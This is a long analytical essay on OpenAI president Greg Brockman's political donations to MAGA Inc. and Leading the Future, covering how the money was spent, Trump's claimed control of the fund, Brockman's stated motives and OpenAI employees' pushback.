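Many of the new donors came from industries where federal decisions are worth a lot of money. Crypto.com spent nearly $2 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, including the agency that regulates prediction markets. Palantir sells software to the government. The private equity executive William Ford, who gave $1.25 million just before the inauguration, sits on the board of TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. Two owners of Extremity Care, which sells wound-care products covered by Medicare, gave $2.5 million each. OpenAI is in a similar position because of its interest in AI regulation and data centers.

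The pattern continued into 2026. At least four of the five donors of more than $1 million in one recent monthly filing had federal contracts or policies they wanted to influence, according to a CNN report quoted by Political Wire (2026). CNN called its evidence "circumstantial", which seems fair. Federal policy affects nearly every large US business, so a reporter will find something the government could do for almost any billionaire. A stronger test, which neither NBC News nor NOTUS attempted, would compare the donors with equally rich people in the same industries who gave nothing.

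The established donors also had such interests. Yass's firm invests in TikTok's parent, and Kelcy Warren's company runs pipelines. Such interests therefore cannot by themselves explain why the new donors began giving when they did. The timing is more suggestive because, as NBC News points out, the money arrived while Trump was governing or preparing to govern, not while he was running for office. That timing would suit a donor seeking favor, but it would also suit one who wanted to build up a fund for the midterms.

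Some of the new donors don't fit the pattern well. Lynsi Snyder-Ellingson, the president of the burger chain In-N-Out, gave $2 million in April 2025, and NBC News did not identify a specific federal decision that she or Jones wanted. Fago's son faced sentencing for tax crimes, which gave her a personal reason to want the president's goodwill, but one unrelated to her industry.

Of the new donors NOTUS identified, only Jadeja and Brockman, who replied through OpenAI, responded to its questions. Jadeja said she had been a Democrat for 30 years before the Biden administration's immigration policies left her "really spooked". She also objected to the administration's refusal to discuss Biden's health and to Democrats' opposition to voter ID. She praised Trump for largely closing the border and attracting foreign investment. She said that donating to MAGA Inc. brought no special privileges "except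 sincere thank you", and that she liked the committee's polling data.

Jadeja's denial that she received favors is weak evidence, because a donor would be likely to deny it either way. She has also posted pictures of herself with Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, so she had some contact with people in power. But her complaints are specific, and most have no obvious connection to a venture capitalist's income. Like Brockman, she came from Silicon Valley and had given to Clinton in 2016. If her account is even partly true, she gave to the same super PAC in the same season largely because of immigration and voting rules.

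## How MAGA Inc. spent its money, and who controlled it

MAGA Inc. left nearly all of its money in the bank for most of a year after the Brockmans gave. On July 31, 2026, it had $403.5 million on hand and had spent only $12.5 million since January 1, according to its July report. By November 23, it had under $3.5 million left, according to its post-election filing, as cited in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026).

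### Why nobody can trace the gift to an advertisement

All of MAGA Inc.'s donations go into one account. Its FEC reports list donations and payments on separate schedules and don't link payments to specific donations. In July 2026, for example, it took in $1 million from the sugar company Florida Crystals, about $1.4 million from GEO Reentry Services and $608,896 in bank interest. In the same month it paid $16,200 for a data subscription and several bank fees of $25. Nobody can determine which donor's money covered these payments or a $7 million advertising purchase.

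Given the final balance, at most $3.5 million of the Brockmans' gift could still have been in the account on November 23, so MAGA Inc. had spent at least $21.5 million of it under any accounting rule. If every donor is assigned a proportional share of everything the committee bought, the Brockmans' share is about 5%, or roughly $1.6 million of the $30.1 million that MAGA Inc. spent against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. That calculation is a bookkeeping convention, and it doesn't mean that the couple chose the race or knew about it in advance.

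### How the money moved through other groups

MAGA Inc.'s network was slow to start on the general election. Its first general-election ads appeared on September 2, cost about $1 million and were mostly about Trump, according to *Trump’s Super PAC Is Running Midterm Ads* (Kalra, 2026). Securing American Greatness, the nonprofit that does not name its donors, paid for them. Until then, much of Trump's spending had gone to his preferred candidates in Republican primaries, and some Republican lawmakers were complaining that he was doing too little to protect their majorities.

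The first large purchase MAGA Inc. made itself in a competitive general-election race was $10 million of advertising for Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent. The purchase followed weeks of appeals from Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *MAGA Inc. sends $10 million to back Paxton in Texas*. Outside Texas, MAGA Inc. paid for most of its advertising through a new super PAC called No Going Back. Legum (2026) reported in *How Trump is spending his $400 million war chest* that the two groups reserved more than $81 million of advertising in the two weeks after August 31.

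Legum thinks the operation used a second group to keep MAGA Inc.'s unpopular name out of the ads, because MAGA Inc. must state its responsibility in any ad it buys directly. That is plausible, and it would explain why the exception was a conservative state, but he cites nobody inside the operation. The arrangement also made donors harder to trace. A viewer who looked up No Going Back's donors would find MAGA Inc., and would then have to look up MAGA Inc.'s donors to find the Brockmans.

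By October 14, MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million and spent $308.9 million since the start of 2025, and it had $164.3 million on hand, according to PaidForPolitics. Its post-election report, filed on December 3, shows more than $170 million of further spending in the last three weeks of the campaign. The committee spent about $480 million over the two years, roughly $8 million of it in 2025. It began 2026 with $304.4 million, took in another $170.3 million and finished with $3.5 million, so it spent about $471 million that year. Greenwood gives about $471 million as the total for the election cycle, but that figure seems to cover 2026 alone.

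Yet PaidForPolitics lists only $44.1 million as MAGA Inc.'s own outside spending in House and Senate races, even with filings through November 29. The FEC attributes an independent expenditure to the group that buys the advertisement, so money that MAGA Inc. gave to another super PAC counts as the recipient's spending. No Going Back received $265 million from MAGA Inc., Greenwood reports, and another new group, Safety & Affordability PAC, received about $61.5 million. Together, the two groups received nearly 70% of what MAGA Inc. spent in 2026. MAGA Inc. had sent them about $225 million by mid-October, which accounts for most of the $308.9 million.

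Roughly $100 million of MAGA Inc.'s spending was neither transfers nor the committee's own independent expenditures. Some of it went to polling, text messages, field work and small gifts to other Republican groups, but the published figures don't account for all of it. Greenwood describes $31 million that MAGA Inc. paid to one digital advertising firm in late October as spending in favor of Republican candidates. PaidForPolitics counts only $9.6 million in favor of Republicans over the whole period. Either MAGA Inc. reported most of the $31 million under another heading or one of the two counts is incomplete.

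### What the advertising said

Legum checked several of No Going Back's advertisements and judged them false or misleading. One in New Hampshire attacked Chris Pappas, the Democratic nominee for Senate, for voting against funding for rural hospitals. Pappas had voted against Trump's 2025 budget bill, which cut Medicaid spending in rural areas by $137 billion over ten years. The bill also created a $50 billion rural health fund, presumably the funding the advertisement referred to, but the fund offset only about a third of the cut.

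Another ad criticized Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, for disclosing nearly 100 stock trades late. No Going Back spent more than $1.2 million on it in five days. Legum (2026) acknowledged in *MAGA Inc.'s audacious new ads* that Moskowitz had disclosed the trades late, but Trump had made far more trades and disclosed almost all of them late too. Nothing public suggests that the Brockmans had any say in these messages. Donors to a super PAC give up control of their money, and this money went to attacks over hospital votes and stock trades, which were unrelated to AI.

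### How the candidates did

Democrats won both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate and 260 in the House, according to Inquisitr's *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost* (2026), a digest of reporting by the New York Times and others. In Texas, MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million against Talarico, who won, and $7.5 million for Paxton, which together made up about 85% of its own outside spending.

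PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* measures how much of each group's general-election spending supported the winner or opposed the loser. It uses filings through November 13. No Going Back spent $269.9 million, only slightly more than it had received from MAGA Inc., so its results are in effect MAGA Inc.'s. The MAGA Inc. row below covers only the committee's direct spending and comes from the committee's page on the tracker.

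| Group | Party it supports | Spending in races with a called winner | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Going Back | Republican | $269.9 million | 4% |
| MAGA Inc. | Republican | $41.3 million | 1% |
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
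| HMP | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |

Trump's groups did terribly, but the other large Republican groups did just as badly, so the figures don't show that MAGA Inc. spent its money worse than they did. The whole party lost, which the New York Times, as summarized by Inquisitr, blamed on discontent with Trump and high gas prices caused by the war with Iran. The figures also can't show whether the advertising changed any votes. A MAGA Inc. spokesperson had said that the spending kept races competitive, but testing that would require an estimate of how the same candidates would have done without it.

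MAGA Inc.'s one clear success was its first race, the Tennessee special election. The 1% in the table seems to exclude that race, since the $1.7 million MAGA Inc. spent there was about 4% of the committee's total by itself.

If the Brockmans gave to keep Congress Republican, the donation didn't achieve its purpose. If they wanted the president's goodwill, the election result matters much less, because Trump had the use of a large fund from the day they gave. Now that the money is spent, the fund has lost most of its leverage over Republicans in Congress. Never Surrender, another group over which Trump has some control, still has nearly $55 million, according to Inquisitr, but that is a small fraction of what MAGA Inc. held in the summer.

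### Trump's claims to control the money

In the summer of 2026, Trump began to say in public that he controlled MAGA Inc. In an interview that Punchbowl News published on August 7, a reporter said that Trump's allies controlled the committee. "Not my allies, I control it," Trump replied, and added that he could spend the money on almost anything he wanted. On August 21, he told reporters that he would spend a lot of it on Republican candidates he thought were good.

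Trump went further in the Oval Office on September 4, when he called MAGA Inc.'s funds "my money that I control." When a reporter asked how he decided what to spend and when, he answered, "I sit down and I say, 'let's do this, let's do that.'" Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, collected these statements in a complaint it filed with the FEC in mid-September against Trump, MAGA Inc. and the committee's treasurer.

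On October 6, after the complaint, Trump announced during a dispute over political advertisements originally paid for by the government that he had decided to pay for them with "money I raised for MAGA, Inc." (Sellers 2026, *Trump Is Violating Campaign-Finance Law in Plain Sight*). This is the most specific of his statements because it concerns a particular purchase.

The complaint relies on a 2002 law that bars officeholders from using uncapped donations, known as soft money. It accuses Trump of directing or spending soft money, and MAGA Inc. of raising and spending it while under his control.

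A MAGA Inc. spokesperson called the complaint "frivolous", according to Inquisitr. The committee doesn't seem to have given a fuller public answer, but it could reasonably argue that Trump was boasting. In the same Oval Office exchange, he said the super PAC had "close to a billion dollars", more than twice what its reports show. Someone really running the fund would probably know its balance. James Blair, a longtime Trump adviser and former White House official, manages MAGA Inc., and super PACs commonly use this kind of arrangement to stay formally independent.

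On the other hand, Trump said on September 4 that he was allocating "probably $400, $500 million" to the midterms. MAGA Inc. had spent very little of its money by then, and it spent $471 million over the year. This suggests that Trump controlled the spending but doesn't prove it, because a well-informed ally could have made the same forecast. According to a Reuters story that Sellers cites, Trump was unhappy with the committee's spending in mid-October and questioned the performance of the people running it. That could mean he wasn't making the detailed decisions, or that he regarded the people who made them as his employees.

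Two former FEC commissioners, the Republican Trevor Potter and the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, argued in the Washington Post on October 29 that the law forbids what Trump described. Sellers presents this as a bipartisan verdict, but Potter is also the president of Campaign Legal Center, so his view is not independent of the complaint.

The statements are good evidence that Trump believed he could direct the money, and reasonable evidence that he sometimes did. Proving a violation would take records of who approved the transfers and advertising purchases. FEC reports don't include that information, so an investigator would have to demand it.

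### Why the FEC has not ruled

The FEC cannot open such an investigation because doing so takes four votes, and fewer than four of its six seats are filled. The complaint will probably wait until the president nominates new commissioners and the Senate confirms them. Since the president is the subject of the complaint, he has a large part in deciding when the FEC can consider it.

The Federal Election Commission might not act on the complaint even if it were functioning. In an earlier case, it considered whether Trump had established, financed, maintained or controlled America First Action, a super PAC that supported him in his first term. Three commissioners voted to find reason to believe that he had and two voted against, which left the motion one short of the four votes it needed. The FEC's silence about MAGA Inc. is therefore not evidence that the complaint is right or wrong.

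### What control means for the Brockmans' gift

If Trump chose the races and set the amounts, MAGA Inc. was not independent in the way the courts assumed in their 2010 rulings, and a gift to it is much closer to a gift to him. He could not lawfully have spent the money on himself, but he could have used it to reward allies, threaten opponents and pay for advertisements about his own record, all of which are very useful to a president.

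If Trump controlled MAGA Inc., the ordinary contribution limits would apply to it, and it could legally have accepted only $5,000 from each of the Brockmans in 2025. The complaint does not accuse them or any other donor of breaking the law.

Trump's attitude toward the fund may matter more to the question of influence than his legal position. A president who calls a fund "my money" is likely to feel that its donors gave to him, even if Blair made every decision. This would be true of all the large donors, and it does not show that Trump did anything in return for any of them.

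Trump made these statements about a year after the Brockmans gave, so the statements are not evidence of what the couple believed in September 2025. By that month, however, he had headlined MAGA Inc. dinners at $1 million a person, and the committee was named after his slogan. The Brockmans must have known that he would welcome the money, though they could not have known that he would later claim to control it.

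## What Brockman says about why he gave

Greg Brockman has publicly explained his political giving by saying that AI will matter more than any earlier technology and that the Trump administration has supported it. He has given this explanation in pieces, beginning before the gift became public. Much of what he has said is about his political giving in general, or about Leading the Future, rather than MAGA Inc. in particular.

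### Before the gift became public

On September 4, 2025, eight days before MAGA Inc. received the money, Brockman attended a White House dinner for technology executives. He spoke up when Trump asked whether anyone on his right wanted to say something, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025). Brockman said he was impressed by how the administration had "embraced AI" and that the industry's building program was ten times the size of the Apollo program. He added that the most important thing to him was what AI would do for everyone, and he thanked the administration for approaching it with optimism.

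The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025), a collection of the executives' praise issued the next day, includes Brockman's lines about infrastructure and optimism but omits the one about what AI would do for everyone. The omitted line is more useful for judging his motive than his praise is, since a president's guests are usually polite, and Sam Altman, Sergey Brin, Tim Cook and others thanked Trump in much the same terms that evening. Brockman also named AI's effect on everyone as his main concern nearly four months before the public learned of his gift to MAGA Inc. However, the press had already reported his backing of Leading the Future, so he may have had some political spending to defend.

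On December 31 Brockman published a note on X about AI's progress during the year. He wrote that he and Anna had "started getting involved politically, including through political contributions", in support of American innovation and of dialogue between the government and the technology sector. *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* (Field 2026, The Verge) quotes him welcoming the president's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community". NOTUS reported that he also wrote that the United States had to work closely with researchers and entrepreneurs to develop AI responsibly and stay competitive. telecomlive.in's *OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman’s long note on AI progress* adds that he was pleased that leaders in Washington were taking American leadership in AI seriously. In the passages these outlets published, he did not name MAGA Inc. or give an amount.

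MAGA Inc. filed its report the next day. The committee had probably known the due date for weeks, so Brockman could have known when his name would become public. If he did, the note let him explain himself before reporters asked. But he may just have been looking back on the year, as people often do on December 31, and anyone who followed him on X already knew about the donation to Leading the Future.

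Brockman added little in public during January. Early that month, The Decoder wrote that he had not commented on his support for Trump. He had not explained the gift, but The Decoder overlooked the thanks in his New Year's Eve note. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Field, whose story appeared on January 26. When NOTUS later asked about the donations, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the note.

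### The interviews of 2026

Brockman explained his reasons at greater length in a Wired interview published in February 2026. He called AI "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and said getting it right and making it benefit everyone was the most important thing, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He also said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Attack of the Fanboy, which also reported on the interview, describes his aim as shaping AI policy rather than supporting a party. Gizmodo's article is openly hostile to him and to Trump, so its quotations are more useful than its commentary.

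The interview apparently took place before federal agents killed Renee Good on January 7 and Alex Pretti on January 24 during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Wired later asked Brockman for a response. He declined to comment directly on the killings and said AI was "a uniting technology" that could be bigger than the country's divisions. Gizmodo dismissed this as public relations. Field reported that Pretti's death had revived online discussion of the donation, which had been public for more than three weeks.

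In May, Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions. He has also said that he gave to the group in a personal capacity. Stan takes both remarks from a Wall Street Journal report. They concern only Leading the Future, so they don't establish whether he feels the same way about MAGA Inc.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in September 2026, Brockman said that while he was still at Stripe, he ran a weekly reading group on the safety and long-term future of AI. By 2015 he had concluded that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best thing he could do with his career.

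He spoke again at a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, on the day of the midterms and the day after. The interviewer asked what it meant for OpenAI that so many winning candidates had promised to support moratoriums on data centers. Brockman answered that OpenAI had to explain the benefits better to local communities (Shultz, 2026, *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*). He recalled a sugar beet factory near his childhood home that smelled terrible but created many jobs, and he mentioned free lunches that OpenAI sponsors for students in Georgia. He also predicted real progress in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months and spoke of "death becoming a choice".

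Shultz found this condescending because Brockman seemed to assume that voters simply didn't understand AI. Brockman's remarks were not about the donation, but they fit what he had told Wired. Both times, he treated public opposition as a problem to overcome rather than a reason to change course.

### His argument step by step

Put together, Brockman's statements amount to an argument like this:

1. AI will be the most consequential technology people have ever made, so making it go well matters more than other political issues.
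2. AI can benefit everyone only if the government works closely with the people who build it.
3. Public opinion is turning against AI, which puts the government's support at risk.
4. Few politicians will defend an unpopular technology, so those who do need backing.
5. Trump and his administration have defended it, so they deserve support.

The claim that few politicians will defend AI is inferred from Brockman's argument and does not appear in the published passages of the New Year's Eve note or in Gizmodo's report. The argument depends on a claim like this, because if plenty of politicians supported AI anyway, one more friendly president would not be worth $25 million.

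Brockman's worry about public opinion has some support. Gizmodo cites a Pew poll from September 2025, the month of the gift, in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI. A single poll can't show that opinion was getting worse. The success in November 2026 of candidates who opposed data centers is better evidence that supporting AI had become politically damaging, but it came more than a year after the Brockmans gave.

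### Why MAGA Inc. as well as an AI group

This argument explains the donation to Leading the Future much better than the one to MAGA Inc. Leading the Future was set up to influence AI policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, described Brockman as one of the people behind it on August 26, 2025, 17 days before MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' money. If the couple had only wanted more politicians to defend AI, they could have given the whole $50 million to Leading the Future, which specialized in finding them.

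MAGA Inc. supported Republicans in general, and Trump, the politician Brockman had praised, could not run for president again.

Brockman could reply that the president is the politician who matters most to AI. At the September dinner, Trump told the executives that his administration was making it "very easy" for them to get electricity and permits. Leading the Future backs candidates for Congress, so it is a poor way to strengthen a president. A donor who regards Trump as AI's most important ally has a good reason to give to MAGA Inc., and another if he expects a Democratic Congress to obstruct Trump. This also fits Brockman's statements in September and December, when he praised the administration's attitude to AI.

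The reply makes his account coherent but also very close to what his critics suspect. The Decoder suggested that donors like Brockman may hope for access or influence, and that OpenAI stands to gain from the lighter regulation Trump has promised. A donor who wanted to strengthen a helpful president would choose MAGA Inc. because it was close to Trump, but so would a donor who wanted to make sure the help continued, so we can't infer Brockman's motive from his choice of super PAC.

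His concern about public opinion is harder to reconcile with the gift. If AI needs broad support, tying a leading AI company's president to a divisive politician may lose as many supporters as it gains. Gizmodo cited a poll from around the time the interview came out in which only 36% of Americans approved of Trump's performance. Brockman might answer that he wanted the government's help more than popularity, and that only the people in office could provide that help.

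If that was his reasoning, he should be willing to support Democrats too. His support for Leading the Future, which The Information describes as bipartisan, is some evidence that he is nonpartisan, but his donation to MAGA Inc. is not. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Whether Brockman now gives similar amounts to Democrats who favor AI will be better evidence of how partisan he is than another interview.

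A gift to MAGA Inc. also helps the rest of Trump's program, including immigration enforcement. The Minneapolis killings came about four months after the gift, so they cannot have influenced the Brockmans' decision. Donors who care mostly about one issue often support politicians they disagree with on others. Someone who really believes that AI matters more than any other issue could give to Trump while opposing his immigration policy.

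But Brockman did not say that he opposed the enforcement. In May he said he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's decisions, so he is willing to criticize at least some causes he funds. He refused to comment on the killings, so it is unclear whether he objects to the enforcement, supports it or thinks it is not his business to say. In all three cases he has an obvious reason to stay quiet, because his company needs the administration's cooperation.

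### Whether he gave "in a personal capacity"

Brockman used the phrase "personal capacity" about Leading the Future. Whether it also fits the MAGA Inc. gift depends on what it means. The public record supports the phrase if it means that the couple spent their own money and made their own decision. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for the gift or reimbursed them. But Brockman's own explanation counts against the idea that the gift had nothing to do with OpenAI.

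Brockman describes his personal goals and OpenAI's in nearly the same words. He told Stratechery that before OpenAI existed he wanted to help AI "go slightly better than it would without me". Later in the interview he said people had started OpenAI to help the technology go in a slightly more positive direction "than it would without us". He says he gave money so that AI would benefit everyone, which is also OpenAI's stated purpose.

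His job makes the two even harder to separate. In early October 2025, less than a month after the gift, he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, went on television news to announce a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Goldman reports that it would put hundreds of thousands of AMD chips into OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Brockman was in charge of that expansion, so the administration's help with electricity and permits helped him do his job.

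A person can share an employer's goals and still act for himself. If the head of a conservation charity gave her own money to candidates with strong environmental policies, most people would call it a personal donation. It would be strange to expect Brockman to give only to causes unrelated to his work since 2015. OpenAI's handling of questions about the gift doesn't prove much about whether he was acting for the company, because press offices often answer for senior executives.

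This defends the phrase well as a description of who decided to give, but it does not separate OpenAI's mission from its business. Faster permits and lighter regulation could advance both, and Brockman may see little difference between them if he believes OpenAI's success is one of the best ways to make AI benefit everyone. He could then be sincere about the mission and still have given partly because he expected OpenAI to do well under Trump.

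### How much his own account can establish

Brockman's statements are reasonable evidence that he believes AI is extremely important. He said much the same thing before the gift, in September 2025, as he told Wired after it. He was already thinking about the long-term stakes in 2019. According to Field, he argued in a blog post he co-wrote that year for dealing with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, before anyone builds it.

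That belief can't by itself explain the gift, because he had held it for about ten years while giving almost nothing to politicians. By 2025, he had become far richer, the administration was friendly to AI companies, and OpenAI needed an enormous amount of power and land. In the published explanations, Brockman emphasizes the administration's attitude and the public's growing hostility to AI, and says much less about what OpenAI stood to gain.

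Brockman's views on policy may also have changed. Field contrasts the 2019 post with more recent ones in which he recommends a "growth-focused mindset". She slightly overstates the contrast, since Brockman also wrote in December 2025 that AI should be developed responsibly. But NOTUS reports that he had argued for minimal government regulation before the gift became public, so he may have given partly because he agreed with Trump about regulation in general. That would be an ordinary reason to make a political donation, and it wouldn't depend on concern for OpenAI's mission.

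A donor would describe his motives in public much as Brockman has whether or not he hoped for favors, so more interviews are unlikely to settle whether Brockman did. He may not fully know his own reasons, and he is a less reliable source on those of Anna, who gave half the money.

Private messages from the summer of 2025 would be much better evidence, especially any between the Brockmans and MAGA Inc.'s fundraisers, because the couple would have written them before they had a gift to defend. A large donation to a politician who supported AI but opposed OpenAI's commercial interests would also help Brockman's case, since he would be spending money on the mission in a way that hurt the company.

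## How OpenAI's staff and customers reacted

The gift to MAGA Inc. set off a customer boycott of ChatGPT. OpenAI's employees protested mostly against the Brockmans' equally large gift to Leading the Future in 2025. The fall 2026 headlines about Greg Brockman backing down concerned a second donation he had planned for Leading the Future, not the gift to MAGA Inc.

### The gift to Leading the Future

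Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced backing. The network includes a main super PAC, partisan affiliates such as Think Big, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Two political consultants run it. Josh Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign.

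Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the founders hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Vlasto also advises. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California who lost her primary, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. A fund like this can also influence politicians it spends nothing on, because they have seen what happened to others.

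The network's leaders objected most to a "patchwork" of state AI laws. In 2025 the network ran a $10 million campaign for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It denies wanting to block all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

Leading the Future's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million to keep him out of Congress, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, even though groups that favor stricter rules spent more than $19 million supporting him.

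*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. The AI groups became much more cautious after that, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, as much as the Brockmans gave together. These donations made up about 99% of the $75.8 million that the main super PAC had raised by June 30, 2026. The other backers named at the launch, including the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, must have given that committee very little by then.

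The Brockmans had also promised $25 million for 2026. Their involvement made Leading the Future look to many people like an OpenAI project. Without them, it would have been almost entirely a project of one venture capital firm's founders.

### The May meeting and the June statement

Some OpenAI employees had shown political discontent in January 2026, when several signed a letter to technology chief executives about the immigration crackdown, Field reported. The letter is at most indirect evidence of what the signers thought about the gift to MAGA Inc.

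That spring, employees took more specific complaints to OpenAI's global affairs team, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The complaints concerned the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future and its lobbying. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain how the company was connected to Leading the Future. This account comes from one employee, whom Transformer does not name.

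Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement to staff on June 1. OpenAI published the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the same day. The company said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal, and said it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

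OpenAI did not mention MAGA Inc. Its denial of corporate donations covers the group, since MAGA Inc. is a super PAC, and so does its sentence about outside groups. But the company answered questions about Leading the Future by name, five months after newspapers had reported Brockman's gift of the same size to MAGA Inc. This suggests that the Leading the Future donation was the one causing trouble inside the company.

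The statement pleased some of the people who had been complaining. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, welcomed having something to show congressional staff. His remark suggests a practical reason for the dispute, which is that OpenAI employees who talked to Congress about AI safety had to explain why the company's president was funding a campaign against some of the politicians who agreed with them.

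The Tech Oversight Project, an outside advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" and pointed out that Brockman had helped found the super PAC and supplied about a third of its money. But OpenAI had acknowledged his support in the statement, so his donations alone don't prove that it lied.

### Whether OpenAI had a part in Leading the Future

Transformer found better evidence against the company's account. On May 3, Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, texted the outlet that four entities were funding his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." When Transformer later asked who did what, he said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

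A Leading the Future spokesman denied that any part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company or the Brockmans had given to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may just have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. The FEC's records fit this reading for the super PAC, since they list the Brockmans as individuals. Build American AI's donors are not public, so the reading can't be checked there. Even if it was shorthand, it suggests that a man running part of the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's and believed it came with some influence.

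Lehane's role is also awkward for OpenAI because he advised on setting up the network. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the network's founders had consulted him, but said he had no current involvement. The June statement left this out. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he also chose Vlasto as a leader, and neither organization denied this when asked. That remains a rumor, but the confirmed consultation is enough to show that a senior OpenAI executive was involved at the start.

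Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". Brockman therefore discussed his giving with the executive in charge of OpenAI's relations with government. Lehane's published remarks don't establish whether they discussed MAGA Inc. or whether they talked before September 2025. If they discussed MAGA Inc. before then, OpenAI would have known about the gift in advance, though the decision could still have been Brockman's own.

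Leading the Future's positions moved closer to OpenAI's during the same weeks. After its employees objected, OpenAI stopped supporting the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, and Leading the Future backed the RAISE Act, whose sponsor it had spent millions opposing. Transformer suggests the network was trying to please both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which disagreed about state laws.

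That is possible, but Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, when the group had little to lose by supporting it. Public opinion was also turning against AI companies, which would have pushed both OpenAI and the super PAC in the same direction even if neither was following the other.

### The message to staff and the rival super PAC

About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to employees on Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

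Brockman also wrote that he had been thinking about "how to turn the ship on it", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He may have meant changing the super PAC's course, which would imply that he expected to have influence over it, or just repairing the damage at OpenAI. In the published passages, he did not say that he regretted the first $25 million.

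The message was private, and employees went on organizing. Later that month, a group of tech workers and unions launched Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC meant to counter the industry's political money. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million effort. The PAC's FEC report shows receipts of only $741,778 through June 30, so most of the $5 million was still planned or pledged.

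By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. Research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of that, and three others whose names are public, including Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He said the decision to donate was "easy" because the group was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires.

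He also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, another super PAC supporting Bores. His political gifts totaled at least $428,000, roughly twice what the seven employees together had given Guardrails Alliance.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local examined FEC filings through June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees had given a total of $86,000 directly to Bores, and 17 had given a total of $93,000 to Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind an AI safety bill that OpenAI's leaders opposed. It found no employee who gave close to as much as Brockman.

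These donors are a small, self-selected group, and several work on safety, so we can't infer from their gifts what most OpenAI employees thought. The gifts do show that some were angry enough to spend a lot of their own money, under their own names, opposing a cause their company's president was funding. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that this could even reflect well on OpenAI, since its staff evidently felt free to oppose their leaders.

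They also had some power over those leaders. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that workers at OpenAI and Anthropic have skills that are hard to replace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his employees gave to the same side, so Anthropic was an obvious alternative for an OpenAI researcher unhappy about Brockman's politics. Even if Brockman could ignore $215,000 in opposing contributions, he might still worry about losing the people who made them.

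### Why he dropped the pledge

The public learned of Brockman's decision on September 30, when the New York Times reported on the Slack message. The Wall Street Journal published its own report. Semafor ran Lovely's story on October 2 under a headline crediting employees with forcing him to back down. Guardrails Alliance also claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had worked.

Brockman's message supports this explanation, since the only reason he gave in the published passages was the effect on the company and its staff. But he was writing to those staff, so he had good reason to tell them he had listened.

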